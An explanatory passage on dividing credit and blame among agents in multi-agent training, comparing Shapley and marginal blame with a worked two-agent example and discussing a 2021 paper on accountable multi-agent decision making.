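There is less reason in training than in banking or law to require that shares sum to the total. Nobody has to fund training rewards, so a trainer can give every agent its full marginal contribution. Yang and colleagues want credits that sum to the team's score partly to keep rewards within bounds, but a trainer could also do that by multiplying all the rewards by a constant fixed in advance. A harder problem is that every agent's marginal reward can be zero when only a joint change would help.

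In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic measured a team's shortfall as the best result it could have achieved minus its actual result. They proved that no rule for dividing the blame for this shortfall can always satisfy adding-up, symmetry and the null-player axiom while also ensuring that an agent does not get more blame for switching to behaviour that gives the team an equal or better result when the others carry on as before.

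The Shapley rule satisfies the three axioms but fails the further condition. For example, suppose one agent chooses between a joint plan, which produces 10 if a second agent cooperates and nothing otherwise, and a safe plan, which always produces 2. The second agent does not cooperate.

| First agent's choice | Result | Shortfall | Shapley blame, first and second agent | Marginal blame, first and second agent |
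|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 0 | 10 | 1 and 9 | 2 and 10 |
| Safe plan | 2 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |

Marginal blame is the improvement an agent could have achieved by changing only its own behaviour. When the first agent switches to the safe plan, the result rises from 0 to 2 and the agent's marginal blame falls from 2 to 0, as it should for an agent that has done better. Its Shapley blame rises from 1 to 4, because the second agent can no longer rescue the joint plan by cooperating. Training on Shapley blame would therefore teach the first agent to stick with a plan that keeps failing. However, marginal blame does not match the total shortfall under either plan. It sums to 12 under the joint plan, which is more than the shortfall, and accounts for none of the shortfall under the safe plan, where both agents would have to change together to reach 10.

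Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that satisfies weaker versions of the conflicting conditions but usually assigns less blame in total. They also argue that when investigators have only an estimate of how each agent behaves, this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, in keeping with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, the rules that assigned more of the shortfall were typically less robust to errors in those estimates.
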